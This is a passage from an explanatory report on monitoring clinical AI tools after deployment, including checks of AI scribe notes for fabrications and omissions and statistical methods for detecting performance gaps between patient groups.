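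A sentence can be similar to a claim without supporting it. "Nitrofurantoin for three days" and "nitrofurantoin for seven days" are almost identical, so a check based on similarity could easily mark the wrong one as verified.

Requiring exact quotations is a stricter test. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), 14 language models answered 222 invented clinical questions from four guidelines and supported their claims with verbatim quotes. Ordinary software can confirm that a quote appears in the source, and a language model assesses whether it supports the claim. A scribe could quote its transcript in the same way, so an invented examination would have no quote or one that obviously didn't fit.

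### What LLM judges miss

An LLM judge can also read the source and the whole draft in one pass and return a verdict, which is simpler and cheaper than checking each claim separately. *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that completed the PDSQI-9 in 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians. The intraclass correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians' scores was 0.818.

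*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. In the 13 studies examined for simple agreement, LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Judges generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit scoring rules. Agreement also depends heavily on the comparison used. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

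A judge may accept mistakes made by the model that wrote the note because the two can share blind spots, especially if they come from the same developer. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, so a hospital should find out which model its scribe uses before choosing a judge. Judges can also hallucinate. Li and colleagues describe judges that invented flaws in the text they were assessing or changed the task.

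In August 2026, Fox and colleagues showed that LLM judges are much better at detecting added or altered facts in notes than at detecting omissions. They verified notes against transcripts, then made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202. Eight versions of a judge then assessed the copies and the originals. The versions differed in whether the judge had to look for omissions, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

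The eight versions of the judge rated the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when information had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%. A separate judge that the researchers' company uses in production had the same weakness, scoring 89% for added or altered facts and 52% for omissions.

A hospital has no clean copy for comparison, so the researchers also tested notes one at a time. The best version of the judge that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, too small a difference to be of much use. Most changes to the wording, repeated votes and automated prompt tuning mainly changed how often the judge flagged notes and did little to help it distinguish notes with omissions from clean ones.

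Omissions are harder for a judge to detect than fabrications, probably because the judge can look up a fabricated sentence in the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to look up. To find omissions, the software was changed to list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each one is in the note. One version does this in separate steps and flags the note if any fact it has graded as critical is missing. Another uses a single prompt with extra time to reason.

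| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes-or-no judge, run eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| List and check, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The version with separate steps costs about ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it directly. The single prompt gives only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note. Neither version could reliably detect a fact that was missing from its proper section but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

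The alarm thresholds produced more false alarms on real products. On 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in the researchers' earlier audit, the false alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the separate steps and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some of these alarms may have been genuine omissions that the audit's strict panel had rejected. With a new threshold set on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with an omission and 5.2% of notes without one. A hospital would have to set its own threshold in the same way.

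The hospital needs to run separate checks for omissions and fabrications. An omission check scores how many facts from the transcript reached the note, and that score doesn't fall when the scribe adds an invented one.

### Comparing repeated drafts

If a model has little information about a detail, it may write something different each time it runs. Farquhar and colleagues used this to detect unreliable answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, with a measure called semantic entropy. The software generates several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, by testing whether each answer implies the other. In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, and the entropy is:

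SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Suppose a scribe drafts the phone note ten times from an unclear transcript. Six drafts give the antibiotic course as three days, three as seven days and one as five days:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Drafts are grouped by meaning, so "for three days" and "a three-day course" belong to the same group. If all ten drafts agreed, the entropy would be zero. The hospital can set a threshold and ask the clinician to confirm any detail whose entropy exceeds it.

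A model that is consistently wrong passes this test, because the entropy measures only how much the answers differ. If the speech recogniser has already turned "three days" into "seven days", all ten drafts will probably repeat the error, and a stock phrase such as "abdomen soft" may also appear every time. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment had the same weakness and let through wrong answers to between 9% and 20% of the questions.

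High entropy doesn't always indicate fabrication either. Two summaries of a long record can include different facts that are all true, which may partly explain why so few regenerated summaries at Mount Sinai had the same meaning as the originals. Generating ten drafts also costs about ten times as much as generating one, not counting the cost of comparing them, and the hospital needs a vendor that allows it. The method is most useful when there is no source to check the output against.

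### Edits, complaints and predicted rejections

Tracking clinicians' edits takes less work. Software can compare every draft with its signed note and count what the clinician removed. A sudden rise in deleted examination findings after an update, for example, would be worth investigating. But many edits only change the style, and a fabrication the clinician missed leaves no edit. Sorting the edits by content helps, because a deleted drug is more informative than a reworded sentence. A request to regenerate a draft is harder to interpret, since the clinician may just have wanted a shorter note.

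Written complaints contain more detail but come from few people. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) left in their scribe app. Of the 50,123 visits the app covered between June 2024 and October 2025, only 467 (0.9%) had a written comment. The comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, one of whom wrote 151 of them.

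Of the 467 comments, 77 weren't about safety. Among the other 390, the largest group (18.5%) was about medicines, including wrong names and doses. Another 17.2% were about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. A person still has to read the comments, because the software that grouped them first put 148 in a "noise" category that clearly included safety problems.

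If fabrications were as common as in the UC Davis pilot, about 5,800 of these notes would have contained one. Even if every safety comment had reported a different fabrication, the comments would have covered only about 7% of them. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as evidence that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

Hospitals can also try to predict which answers users will reject. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers questions about patients in an academic medical centre's record system. Users can give each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they did so for 1,196 of 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026.

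The researchers trained a simple statistical model on the text of each question, the user's job and department, and which language model would answer. It makes its prediction before the answer is generated, so the hospital could add a warning, run an extra check, or withhold the answer. On later questions, it had an AUROC of 0.719 (0.5 would be guessing), compared with 0.618 for a version that used only the question text.

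The final test included 427 rated answers, 168 of which users had rejected. At a strict threshold, the model flagged 25 answers, 22 of them correctly, but missed the other 146 rejections. At a loose threshold, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 answers.

Users' rejections don't reliably identify fabrication. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information and another of missing details about a pacemaker. If a user likes an answer without noticing that part of it is invented, the model learns from it as a success.

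### From flags to an error rate

The share of statements that a detector flags can be very different from the share that are fabricated. Suppose 2% of statements are fabricated, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. For 10,000 statements, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Supported | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
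| All | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 4.74% of statements, more than twice the true fabrication rate, and only 180 of its 474 flags (38%) are correct. Supported statements are so much more common than fabricated ones that a 3% false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

The hospital can still recover the true rate. With *q* as the share flagged, *Se* as sensitivity and *Sp* as specificity:

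true rate = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

= (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 2%

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to adjust disease surveys for imperfect tests. It corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which of the 474 flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on specificity. If the detector's specificity were 96%, the same 4.74% would imply a true rate of 0.9%. At 98%, it would imply 3.1%. To estimate a specificity of about 97% to within one percentage point, the hospital needs human labels for at least 1,100 supported statements, and more if false alarms cluster in certain notes. The test of Mount Sinai's detector included only 295 statements.

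A hospital without reliable figures for sensitivity and specificity can have clinicians check a random sample of the flagged statements and another of the unflagged ones. In this example they would confirm about 38% of the flags and find fabrications in about 0.21% of the rest:

4.74% × 38% + 95.26% × 0.21% = 2%

The second term is hard to measure. Reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged statements would expect to find only two fabrications.

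### A monitoring scheme for a scribe

Before a clinician signs a note written by an AI scribe, software can check the details that could do the most harm if wrong, such as medicines, allergies and examination findings. Simple rules can do some of this, for example by flagging any physical examination recorded for a telephone visit. The software can show each flagged sentence beside the matching passage in the transcript, or show that there isn't one. The hospital should keep these flags few and accurate, because clinicians will soon ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

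After the clinician signs the note, an LLM judge from a different developer than the scribe's model checks every statement in the draft and the signed note, and a separate check looks for omissions. At the prices Fox and colleagues measured, the single-prompt omission check would cost about $460 a month for one version of each note. A basic judge for unsupported statements would cost about $50 a month, though the one they tested flagged 12% of clean notes. At this stage the flags go to the monitoring team, so false alarms don't interrupt clinicians.

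Each month, clinicians also compare 250 randomly chosen notes with their recordings, without seeing the software's labels. They check the draft to measure how often the scribe produces fabricated statements, and the signed version to measure how many of those statements reach the record. If each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take about 83 hours a month, or roughly half of one clinician's working time. The hospital can choose the sample on the day of the visit, keep those recordings until the review is finished, and delete the others on its usual schedule.

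The same sample provides the labels needed to correct for the judge's errors. If each draft has 30 statements, 250 drafts contain 7,500. At a true fabrication rate of 2%, about 150 of these are fabricated and 7,350 are supported, which is enough to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity reasonably well. Over a year, the hospital reviews 3,000 notes. If reviewers find no serious fabrications in the signed versions, the rate of signed notes containing one is probably below 1 in 1,000, provided the reviewers are thorough.

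Complaints, deleted medicines and high-risk flags lead to extra reviews. The hospital leaves these reviews out of the monthly rate unless it reweights them. When a reviewer finds an invented allergy in a signed note, the hospital corrects the record, tells the patient and searches other notes for the same pattern.

The hospital also decides in advance when it would switch off a template or pause the scribe. A monthly sample of 250 notes can reveal a doubling of a 10% error rate but could easily miss a rise from 10% to 12%. The judge's results for all 10,000 notes can show a smaller change sooner. When they show a change, the reviewers re-run the judge on its fixed set of labelled notes to check whether the judge itself has changed.

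## How can subgroup gaps be detected after deployment?

To detect a subgroup gap, the hospital has to compare rates between groups of patients, but the rate for a small group is based on very few cases.

### Deciding what to compare

Before looking at any results, the hospital writes down which groups it will compare, which measure it will use and how large a gap it will tolerate. The groups should reflect how the tool could fail, such as skin colour for a score that uses oximeter readings or interpreter use for a scribe. The measure depends on what staff do when the tool flags a patient. If the hospital makes these choices after seeing the results, it can easily find a gap that isn't there. Ten groups and four measures give 40 comparisons, and about two will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if there are no real gaps.

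*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* builds the tolerance into the test. If M₀ is the tool's performance at release, M₁ its performance now and τ the largest acceptable drop, the alarm sounds only when the data show that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

The same test works for a gap between two groups. Clinicians have to choose τ, because the right value depends on how much harm a missed case does.

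Suppose the largest acceptable gap is five percentage points. If the 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 15 points, the gap is too large. If it runs from −2 to 3 points, the gap is acceptable. An interval from −3 to 14 points includes both acceptable and unacceptable gaps, so the hospital should record the result as unknown.

### How many patients it takes

Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a two-sided 5% test, the hospital needs this many true cases in each group:

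n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

Only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. If 2% of patients have it, finding 196 cases in the smaller group takes about 9,800 patients from that group. If the group makes up 10% of all patients, the hospital has to run the tool on about 98,000 people.

| Aim | Group's share of patients | Cases per group | Patients in total |
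|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tell 80% sensitivity from 90% | 10% | 196 | 98,000 |
| Tell 85% sensitivity from 90% | 10% | 683 | 341,000 |
| Show that a gap is under five points, if both groups are at 90% | 10% | 565 | 283,000 |
| Tell 80% sensitivity from 90% | 1% | 196 | 980,000 |

The last row is for an intersection of groups. If half of the 10% group are women and a fifth of those women are over 75, these older women make up 1% of patients, and the total needed is ten times that for the 10% group.

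These figures assume equal numbers of cases in the two groups. In practice the other 90% of patients supply nine times as many cases, and using all of them reduces the number needed from the smaller group to about 133, which means monitoring roughly 67,000 patients in total. A hospital that runs the tool on 20,000 patients a year would still need more than three years. By then the vendor will probably have updated the software, and the hospital may have bought new scanners.

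After one year, this hospital would have about 40 cases in the smaller group. If the tool detected 32 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 90%, which is too wide for the hospital to tell whether there is a serious problem or none.

False positive rates are easier to compare because they are calculated from the 98% of patients who don't have the disease. The share of patients flagged is easier still, since it requires no diagnosis. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which tests models on standard datasets, also found that audits are harder for measures that depend on the true outcome. Its audit collects evidence until there is enough to tell whether a gap exceeds the tolerance. This is hard when the gap is close to the tolerance, so a hospital with a tolerance of five points is unlikely to get a quick answer if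 the true gap is six.

Ten hospitals of this size could pool their results and reach 98,000 patients in about six months. They would need the same software version, alarm threshold and definition of a case. Pooling can hide a local problem. If two of the hospitals had a 20-point gap and the other eight had none, the average gap would be four points, which is within the tolerance.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) scores how much predictive multiplicity affects a subgroup. Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give the same patient different predictions. The score ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper recommends repeating the audit at each site. For a subgroup that fails the audit, it suggests collecting more data, restricting use of the model, or applying hierarchical shrinkage as a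 temporary measure.

Shrinkage pulls a small group's estimate towards the overall average. For example, if overall sensitivity is 90%, a hospital could add 60 hypothetical cases to each group, 54 of them detected. A group with 32 detections in 40 cases (80%) would then get an estimate of (32 + 54) / 100 = 86%. This stops a few chance misses from causing an alarm, but it also shrinks real gaps, especially in the smallest groups.

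### Tracking a group month by month

A control chart plots a result over time with limits around its normal level. Suppose a hospital network sees 20 true cases a month in one group, which requires 10,000 patients a month at the rates above. The tool normally detects 90% of these cases. The standard error of a monthly result is 6.7 points, so a lower limit set three standard errors below normal is 70%. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it will take about a year on average for a monthly result to fall below that limit.

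A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month separately. The network expects two missed cases a month at 90% sensitivity and four at 80%, so it takes three, the midpoint, as its reference value:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + missed cases − 3)

The alarm sounds when S reaches 5. In this invented series, sensitivity drops to 80% after the third month.

| Month | Missed, out of 20 | Missed − 3 | S |
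|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

The lowest monthly sensitivity was 75%, so the control chart would never have raised an alarm. This CUSUM takes about five months on average to detect the drop. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about once in 300 months, compared with once in 400 for the control chart. A network that runs the CUSUM on 20 groups should therefore expect a false alarm about every 15 months.

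An alarm like this shows that the tool has become worse for one group, but it may have become worse for everyone. To check, the network can run a second CUSUM on all other patients or track the gap itself. *KAISEN* (2026) tracks the gap by applying CUSUM to differences in error rates between groups, and reports the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. It reports finding little earlier work of this kind in clinical AI and describes its own work as an initial probe, not a validated monitoring tool.

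An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to ongoing monitoring because it allows for only one look at the data. If a hospital tests each month's data separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it instead retests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is about 20%, but it keeps rising with every look.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors for subgroup gaps, though not for medical software. Some update an estimate of the gap after each decision and give it an error bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Others give a bound that holds only at a single time chosen in advance. The first kind is less precise, but a hospital can check the estimate whenever it likes.

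Testing many groups raises the same difficulty. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of groups. With ten groups, this raises the cases needed per group from 196 to 333, or 166,000 patients in total. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* points to methods that need fewer cases and limit the share of alarms that are false. These suit a hospital that can investigate a few false alarms, as most can if investigating only means looking more closely at the data.

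### Gaps that open after release

Fairness drift means that a model's performance changes more for some groups than for others, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

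The researchers ran each model in two versions. One never changed. The other was recalibrated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates in the whole population, which happened between two and six times per model. Without updates, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. The updates had mixed effects:

| Model | Accuracy gap between the sexes, no updates | With updates |
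|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Death | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |

The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved it for both but didn't close the gap.

The original pneumonia model's calibration, however, worsened for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, and in later years the updated model had the larger gap. A hospital that tracked only the gap would have preferred the original model, even though its predicted risks were less reliable for men and no more reliable for women. Hospitals therefore need to track each group's results as well as the gap.

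Men had 91% of the operations, so an update that improves the average will mostly fit men. Guan and colleagues describe a related risk with full retraining, in which a model that learns from new patients loses accuracy on rare conditions or particular groups. A hospital can reduce both risks by checking every update's accuracy in each group before it goes live.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%, and they built the models themselves, patterned on a widely used surgical risk calculator. Even their dataset was too small for some subgroup comparisons. In the first test, the mortality model's sensitivity was 8.6 points higher for women, but the interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. The only racial groups they could analyse were Black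 and White patients. The data included 19,688 operations on Asian and Pacific Islander patients over ten years, or about 500 a quarter, which would mean about five deaths a quarter at a death rate of 1%.

### Labels that come late or never

All these methods assume that the hospital learns which patients had the disease or outcome being predicted. For a score that predicts death within 30 days, this takes at least a month. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to use death within five days as an early substitute. This gives a faster warning, but it could create a false gap if deaths in one group tend to come later. Patients who are readmitted to a different hospital may never get a correct label.

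Doctors usually test the patients a tool flags but only some of the rest, so some of the cases it misses are never found and the tool looks better than it is. This is called verification bias, and it can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a tool has a true sensitivity of 70% in both groups below, but doctors test half of the unflagged patients with the disease in group A and only a tenth in group B.

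| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, tested and diagnosed | 70 | 70 |
| Not flagged, but tested and diagnosed | 15 | 3 |
| Not flagged and never diagnosed | 15 | 27 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 82% | 96% |

The tool seems to work much better in group B because doctors find fewer of its mistakes in that group. A hospital that sees this result might look for a problem in group A.

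If the hospital knows that doctors tested one in ten of these patients in group B, it can count each of the three diagnoses ten times. That gives 30 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 70%. But the estimate depends heavily on three people. It would have been 78% with two diagnoses and 64% with four. The correction also assumes that doctors chose whom to test more or less at random. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients removes the need for that assumption, but it means testing people who mostly don't need it.

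### When an alert prevents the event

A correct warning can also look wrong when someone acts on it and prevents the predicted outcome. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission. The clinician sees the score and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days.

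A difference in follow-up appointments alone can make the model appear to perform worse in the group that gets more of them. Suppose the model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, 40% of the flagged patients in each group would be readmitted without follow-up, and an appointment halves that risk. If 80 patients in the first group and 40 in the second get an appointment, the first group has 24 readmissions and the second has 32. The model's positive predictive value then appears to be 24% in the first group and 32% in the second, although the model is equally good in both.

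Feng and colleagues avoid this by fixing the treatment in the definition of performance. For example, performance can be defined as the share of flagged patients who would be readmitted if none of them had a follow-up appointment. To estimate it, the hospital counts the readmissions among flagged patients who had no appointment and divides by their probability of not having one. In the first group, eight of the 20 patients without an appointment were readmitted, and 8 / 0.20 = 40. In the second, 24 of 60 were readmitted, and 24 / 0.60 = 40. Both groups now have the correct value of 40%.

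This works only under two assumptions:

- **Positivity.** Every kind of patient has some chance of going without an appointment and some chance of getting one. If clinicians book one for every high-risk patient, the data contain nobody to show what would have happened otherwise.
- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients who look the same in the record, the clinician's choice has nothing to do with who would have been readmitted anyway. A nurse who books appointments for patients who seem frail, but doesn't write that down, breaks this assumption.

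The first assumption, positivity, is more likely to fail as the model gets better, because clinicians follow it more closely. The second assumption can't be checked from the data. Both can also fail in one group and hold in another, for instance if patients who need an interpreter hardly ever get an appointment. Feng and colleagues suggest giving less weight to groups where positivity nearly fails, or leaving them out. That keeps the statistics sound but may remove from the analysis the patients the hospital was most worried about.

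Randomising who gets an appointment would guarantee the first assumption and make the second unnecessary. The hospital could still favour high-risk patients, provided it knew each patient's chance of being chosen. Clinicians may reasonably object to any randomisation of appointments.

Feng and colleagues compared the options in a simulation in which the model got worse partway through. The decline affected either all patients, a known subgroup with 40% of patients, or a subgroup with 35% of patients that the monitor had defined incorrectly. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the decline affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other settings. It was fastest partly because the model's apparent performance had already dropped on the day the model went live.

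The best method compared each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment they received, to check whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group. It was consistently more powerful than tracking predictive values, overall or by group, and its advantage tended to grow when the change was smaller or affected fewer people. It also doesn't need positivity, the assumption that every type of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. However, its result is harder to explain to a clinician, and it can raise an alarm just because the model was badly calibrated from the start. It also requires separate predictions with and without the treatment, and many risk scores give only one number.

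The smallest affected group in the simulation made up 35% of the patients, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would work for a group of 5%. An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), applied a treatment-adjusted CUSUM to a score for nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from the Covid pandemic. It also used simulations to examine how clinicians' excessive trust in a model can delay the discovery that the model has got worse.

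### Missing and wrong group data

The hospital also has to know who belongs to each group. Patients without a recorded race or ethnicity should form their own group, since the SOFA-2 score was calibrated worst for them in the intensive care study.

Recording patients under the wrong group usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, but a fifth of the cases recorded under B belong to A. The measured sensitivity for B will be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%, so the measured gap will be 16 points instead of 20. Guessing a missing entry from a patient's name or postcode adds errors of this kind. Broad categories such as "non-White" have a similar effect.

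A hospital can ask patients directly for their demographic details and record who gave each answer. For AI scribes, interpreter bookings are probably more useful than the language field in the patient's record, which staff may have filled in years ago.

### Taking labels from radiology reports

For imaging tools, the radiologist's report contains a diagnosis for nearly every scan, and a language model can extract it. Dapamede and colleagues used Llama 3 8B for this at Emory, a small open model that ran on the hospital's own computers. In an earlier check on 500 hand-labelled reports, the model found every lung clot and 93% of brain bleeds, with no false positives.

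Labels from radiology reports can be unreliable. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), Flanders, Peng and colleagues had nine language models read the reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals to check a brain-bleed tool made by Viz.ai. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports and found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to label. For example, a report containing only "no change" doesn't show whether there was a bleed before.

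On the remaining reports, the best open model found 85% of the bleeds and correctly cleared 72% of the scans without one. The models often mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull, because the prompt didn't explain the difference well enough. True performance was probably better, since the radiologists mostly reviewed scans on which the tool and the language models disagreed. The tool's score also depended on which language models supplied the labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.52 against labels from GPT-4o alone and 0.57 against the majority of all nine models.

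Flanders and colleagues didn't report results by patient group, and small labelling errors can badly distort such results. Suppose the labelling model finds every true bleed but also reports a bleed in 1% of scans without one. Suppose also that there are two patient groups with 10,000 scans each, and that the tool's true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 95% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
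|---|---:|---:|
| True bleeds | 500 | 200 |
| Scans wrongly labelled as bleeds | 95 | 98 |
| Labelled bleeds that the tool flags | 455 | 185 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 76% | 62% |

The tool is equally good in both groups, but the labels show a 14-point gap because false labels make up a larger share of the "bleeds" in the group with fewer real ones. Even if a test on 500 reports finds no false positives, it can't rule out an error rate of 0.6%. Before acting on such a gap, radiologists should check a sample of the cases the tool supposedly missed in each group.

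The radiologists in this study had also seen the tool's result when they wrote their reports. If the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist accepts its result, the report will agree with the tool, and the error will be counted as a correct result. The researchers also left out ambiguous reports, which may be more common in patients with earlier surgery or old strokes, so the results may miss errors in these patients. And they didn't record how many scans the tool failed to process. If these failures are more common in one group, that group's measured sensitivity won't reflect them.

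### Monitoring without labels

Without labels, the hospital can still monitor each group separately for changes in the patients' data, the share of patients flagged, or the share for whom the tool gives no result. These checks are quick and inexpensive. Andersen and colleagues warn that their relation to real performance is highly unpredictable, so a change is a reason to collect labels, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the tool is performing well.

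A hospital can also estimate performance from the tool's own predicted risks, but this fails when the tool is badly calibrated for one group. In the opening example of a deterioration tool, this method would estimate a positive predictive value of 65% for both groups, although the true value in group B was 44%.

The Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, compares a tool with other models that do the same task. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five neural networks to detect brain bleeds on up to 18,370 public scans. Each network reads the same scan as the commercial tool, and the share of them that agree with it serves as a measure of confidence. The method needs no access to the inside of the tool. The researchers tested it with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans:

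| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five networks agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement is a useful warning, but nearly a quarter of the tool's errors (138 of 592) occurred with full agreement. Most of these involved very faint bleeds, or features that look like bleeding, which all the models misclassified. If one group's scans contain more of either, the tool will do badly on that group, and so will the monitor, because agreement will remain high.

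The value of a warning also depends on how common bleeds are. When 30% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the low-confidence scans on which the tool reported no bleed improved accuracy by 3.4%, and 1.1% of scans were reviewed unnecessarily. When 5% of patients had a bleed, the gain fell to 0.41% and unnecessary reviews rose to 1.4%. Both gains assume that radiologists correct every error they are warned about.

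Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement between the tool and the monitor over time as a sign of drift, and a hospital could do this separately for each patient group. But Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's performance also varied by gender, age and race, probably because its training data underrepresented some groups or differed from the test data. If agreement falls among older patients, either the tool or the monitor could be at fault, and the hospital would need labelled scans from older patients to determine which.

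### Searching for groups nobody listed

A tool can fail in a group that no one thought to check, such as patients with a pacemaker who were scanned lying on their side. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes software that searches for such groups automatically. A separate model converts each case's features into a list of numbers. The software uses these numbers and the tool's outputs to divide the validation cases into 15 groups in which the tool performs differently. It can then assign each new patient to a group and raise an alert if the tool was less accurate for that group. The groups can also guide retraining, which improved performance for a clinically important group in the paper's experiment.

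The accuracy figures come from the validation data, so this method can't detect a gap that first appears after release until someone labels new cases. A group may also be hard to name, and a doctor can't do much with "group 11" until someone has reviewed its cases and worked out what they share.

Any search will also find groups that look bad by chance. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases in each of 100 groups, with 40 cases per group. About four of the groups will still have a measured sensitivity of 80% or lower. The usual safeguard is to search one half of the data and test the worst groups in the other half, but this leaves fewer cases for each test.

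Few hospitals seem to have used any of these methods for fairness. In a search that ended in November 2023, Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI. Three covered fairness monitoring, and only one of those had put it into practice. Most of the newer methods above come from studies using simulations or past data.

### Testing a language model with matched cases

A hospital can adapt the researchers' tests, which change only the patient's background, for routine use. It writes a fixed set of cases in which race, sex, language or housing shouldn't affect the answer, then creates versions of each case by varying only those details. It runs every version through the tool exactly as clinicians use it, and repeats the test after each update to the model, prompt or template.

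A test that swaps names in prompts also has to run some identical prompts twice. If 4% of answers change between identical runs, a change in 5% of answers after swapping the name is only weak evidence that the name affected them. The direction of the changes also matters, as in the audit of emergency triage.

Suppose swapping the patient's name changes the answer in 10% of pairs, and 60% of those changes go against one group. That group gets the worse answer in 6% of pairs and the better one in 4%. Distinguishing this from an even split takes about 194 changed pairs, or 1,940 pairs in all. A hospital can run that many in an afternoon but would wait years for enough real patients. The pairs should come from many different cases, because ten cases repeated 194 times would mostly measure how the model handles those ten.

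AI scribes can be tested with matched recordings, in which actors with different accents read the same script, with and without an interpreter. Reviewers then compare the fabrications in the resulting notes. These tests can catch an update that makes the tool worse for a group, but they don't measure how often real patients get a worse note.

### Counting fabrications by group

To detect subgroup gaps in fabrication, a hospital has to compare fabrication rates between groups. This is easier than comparing sensitivity, because reviewers can check any note for fabrication, while sensitivity can be measured only in patients who have the disease. Telling a fabrication rate of 10% of notes from one of 20% takes 196 notes per group, which come from 196 visits. Telling a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% takes 196 patients with the disease per group, and if 2% of patients have it, finding that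 many takes about 9,800 visits.

A random sample may still contain too few interpreted visits. If 5% of visits have an interpreter, the monthly sample of 250 notes in the scheme for scribes includes about 12 from interpreted visits, and reaching 196 would take 16 months. If reviewers add 40 interpreted visits a month, they would reach 196 in less than four months, with about 13 extra hours of work a month. Reviewers need to understand both languages, or they will miss errors that the interpreter introduced. If two or three doctors see most of these patients, the hospital also has to compare interpreted visits with the same doctors' other visits. Otherwise a gap could reflect how those doctors speak or which template they use.

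Interpreted visits may also produce longer notes, so the hospital should report the rate per statement as well as the rate per note.

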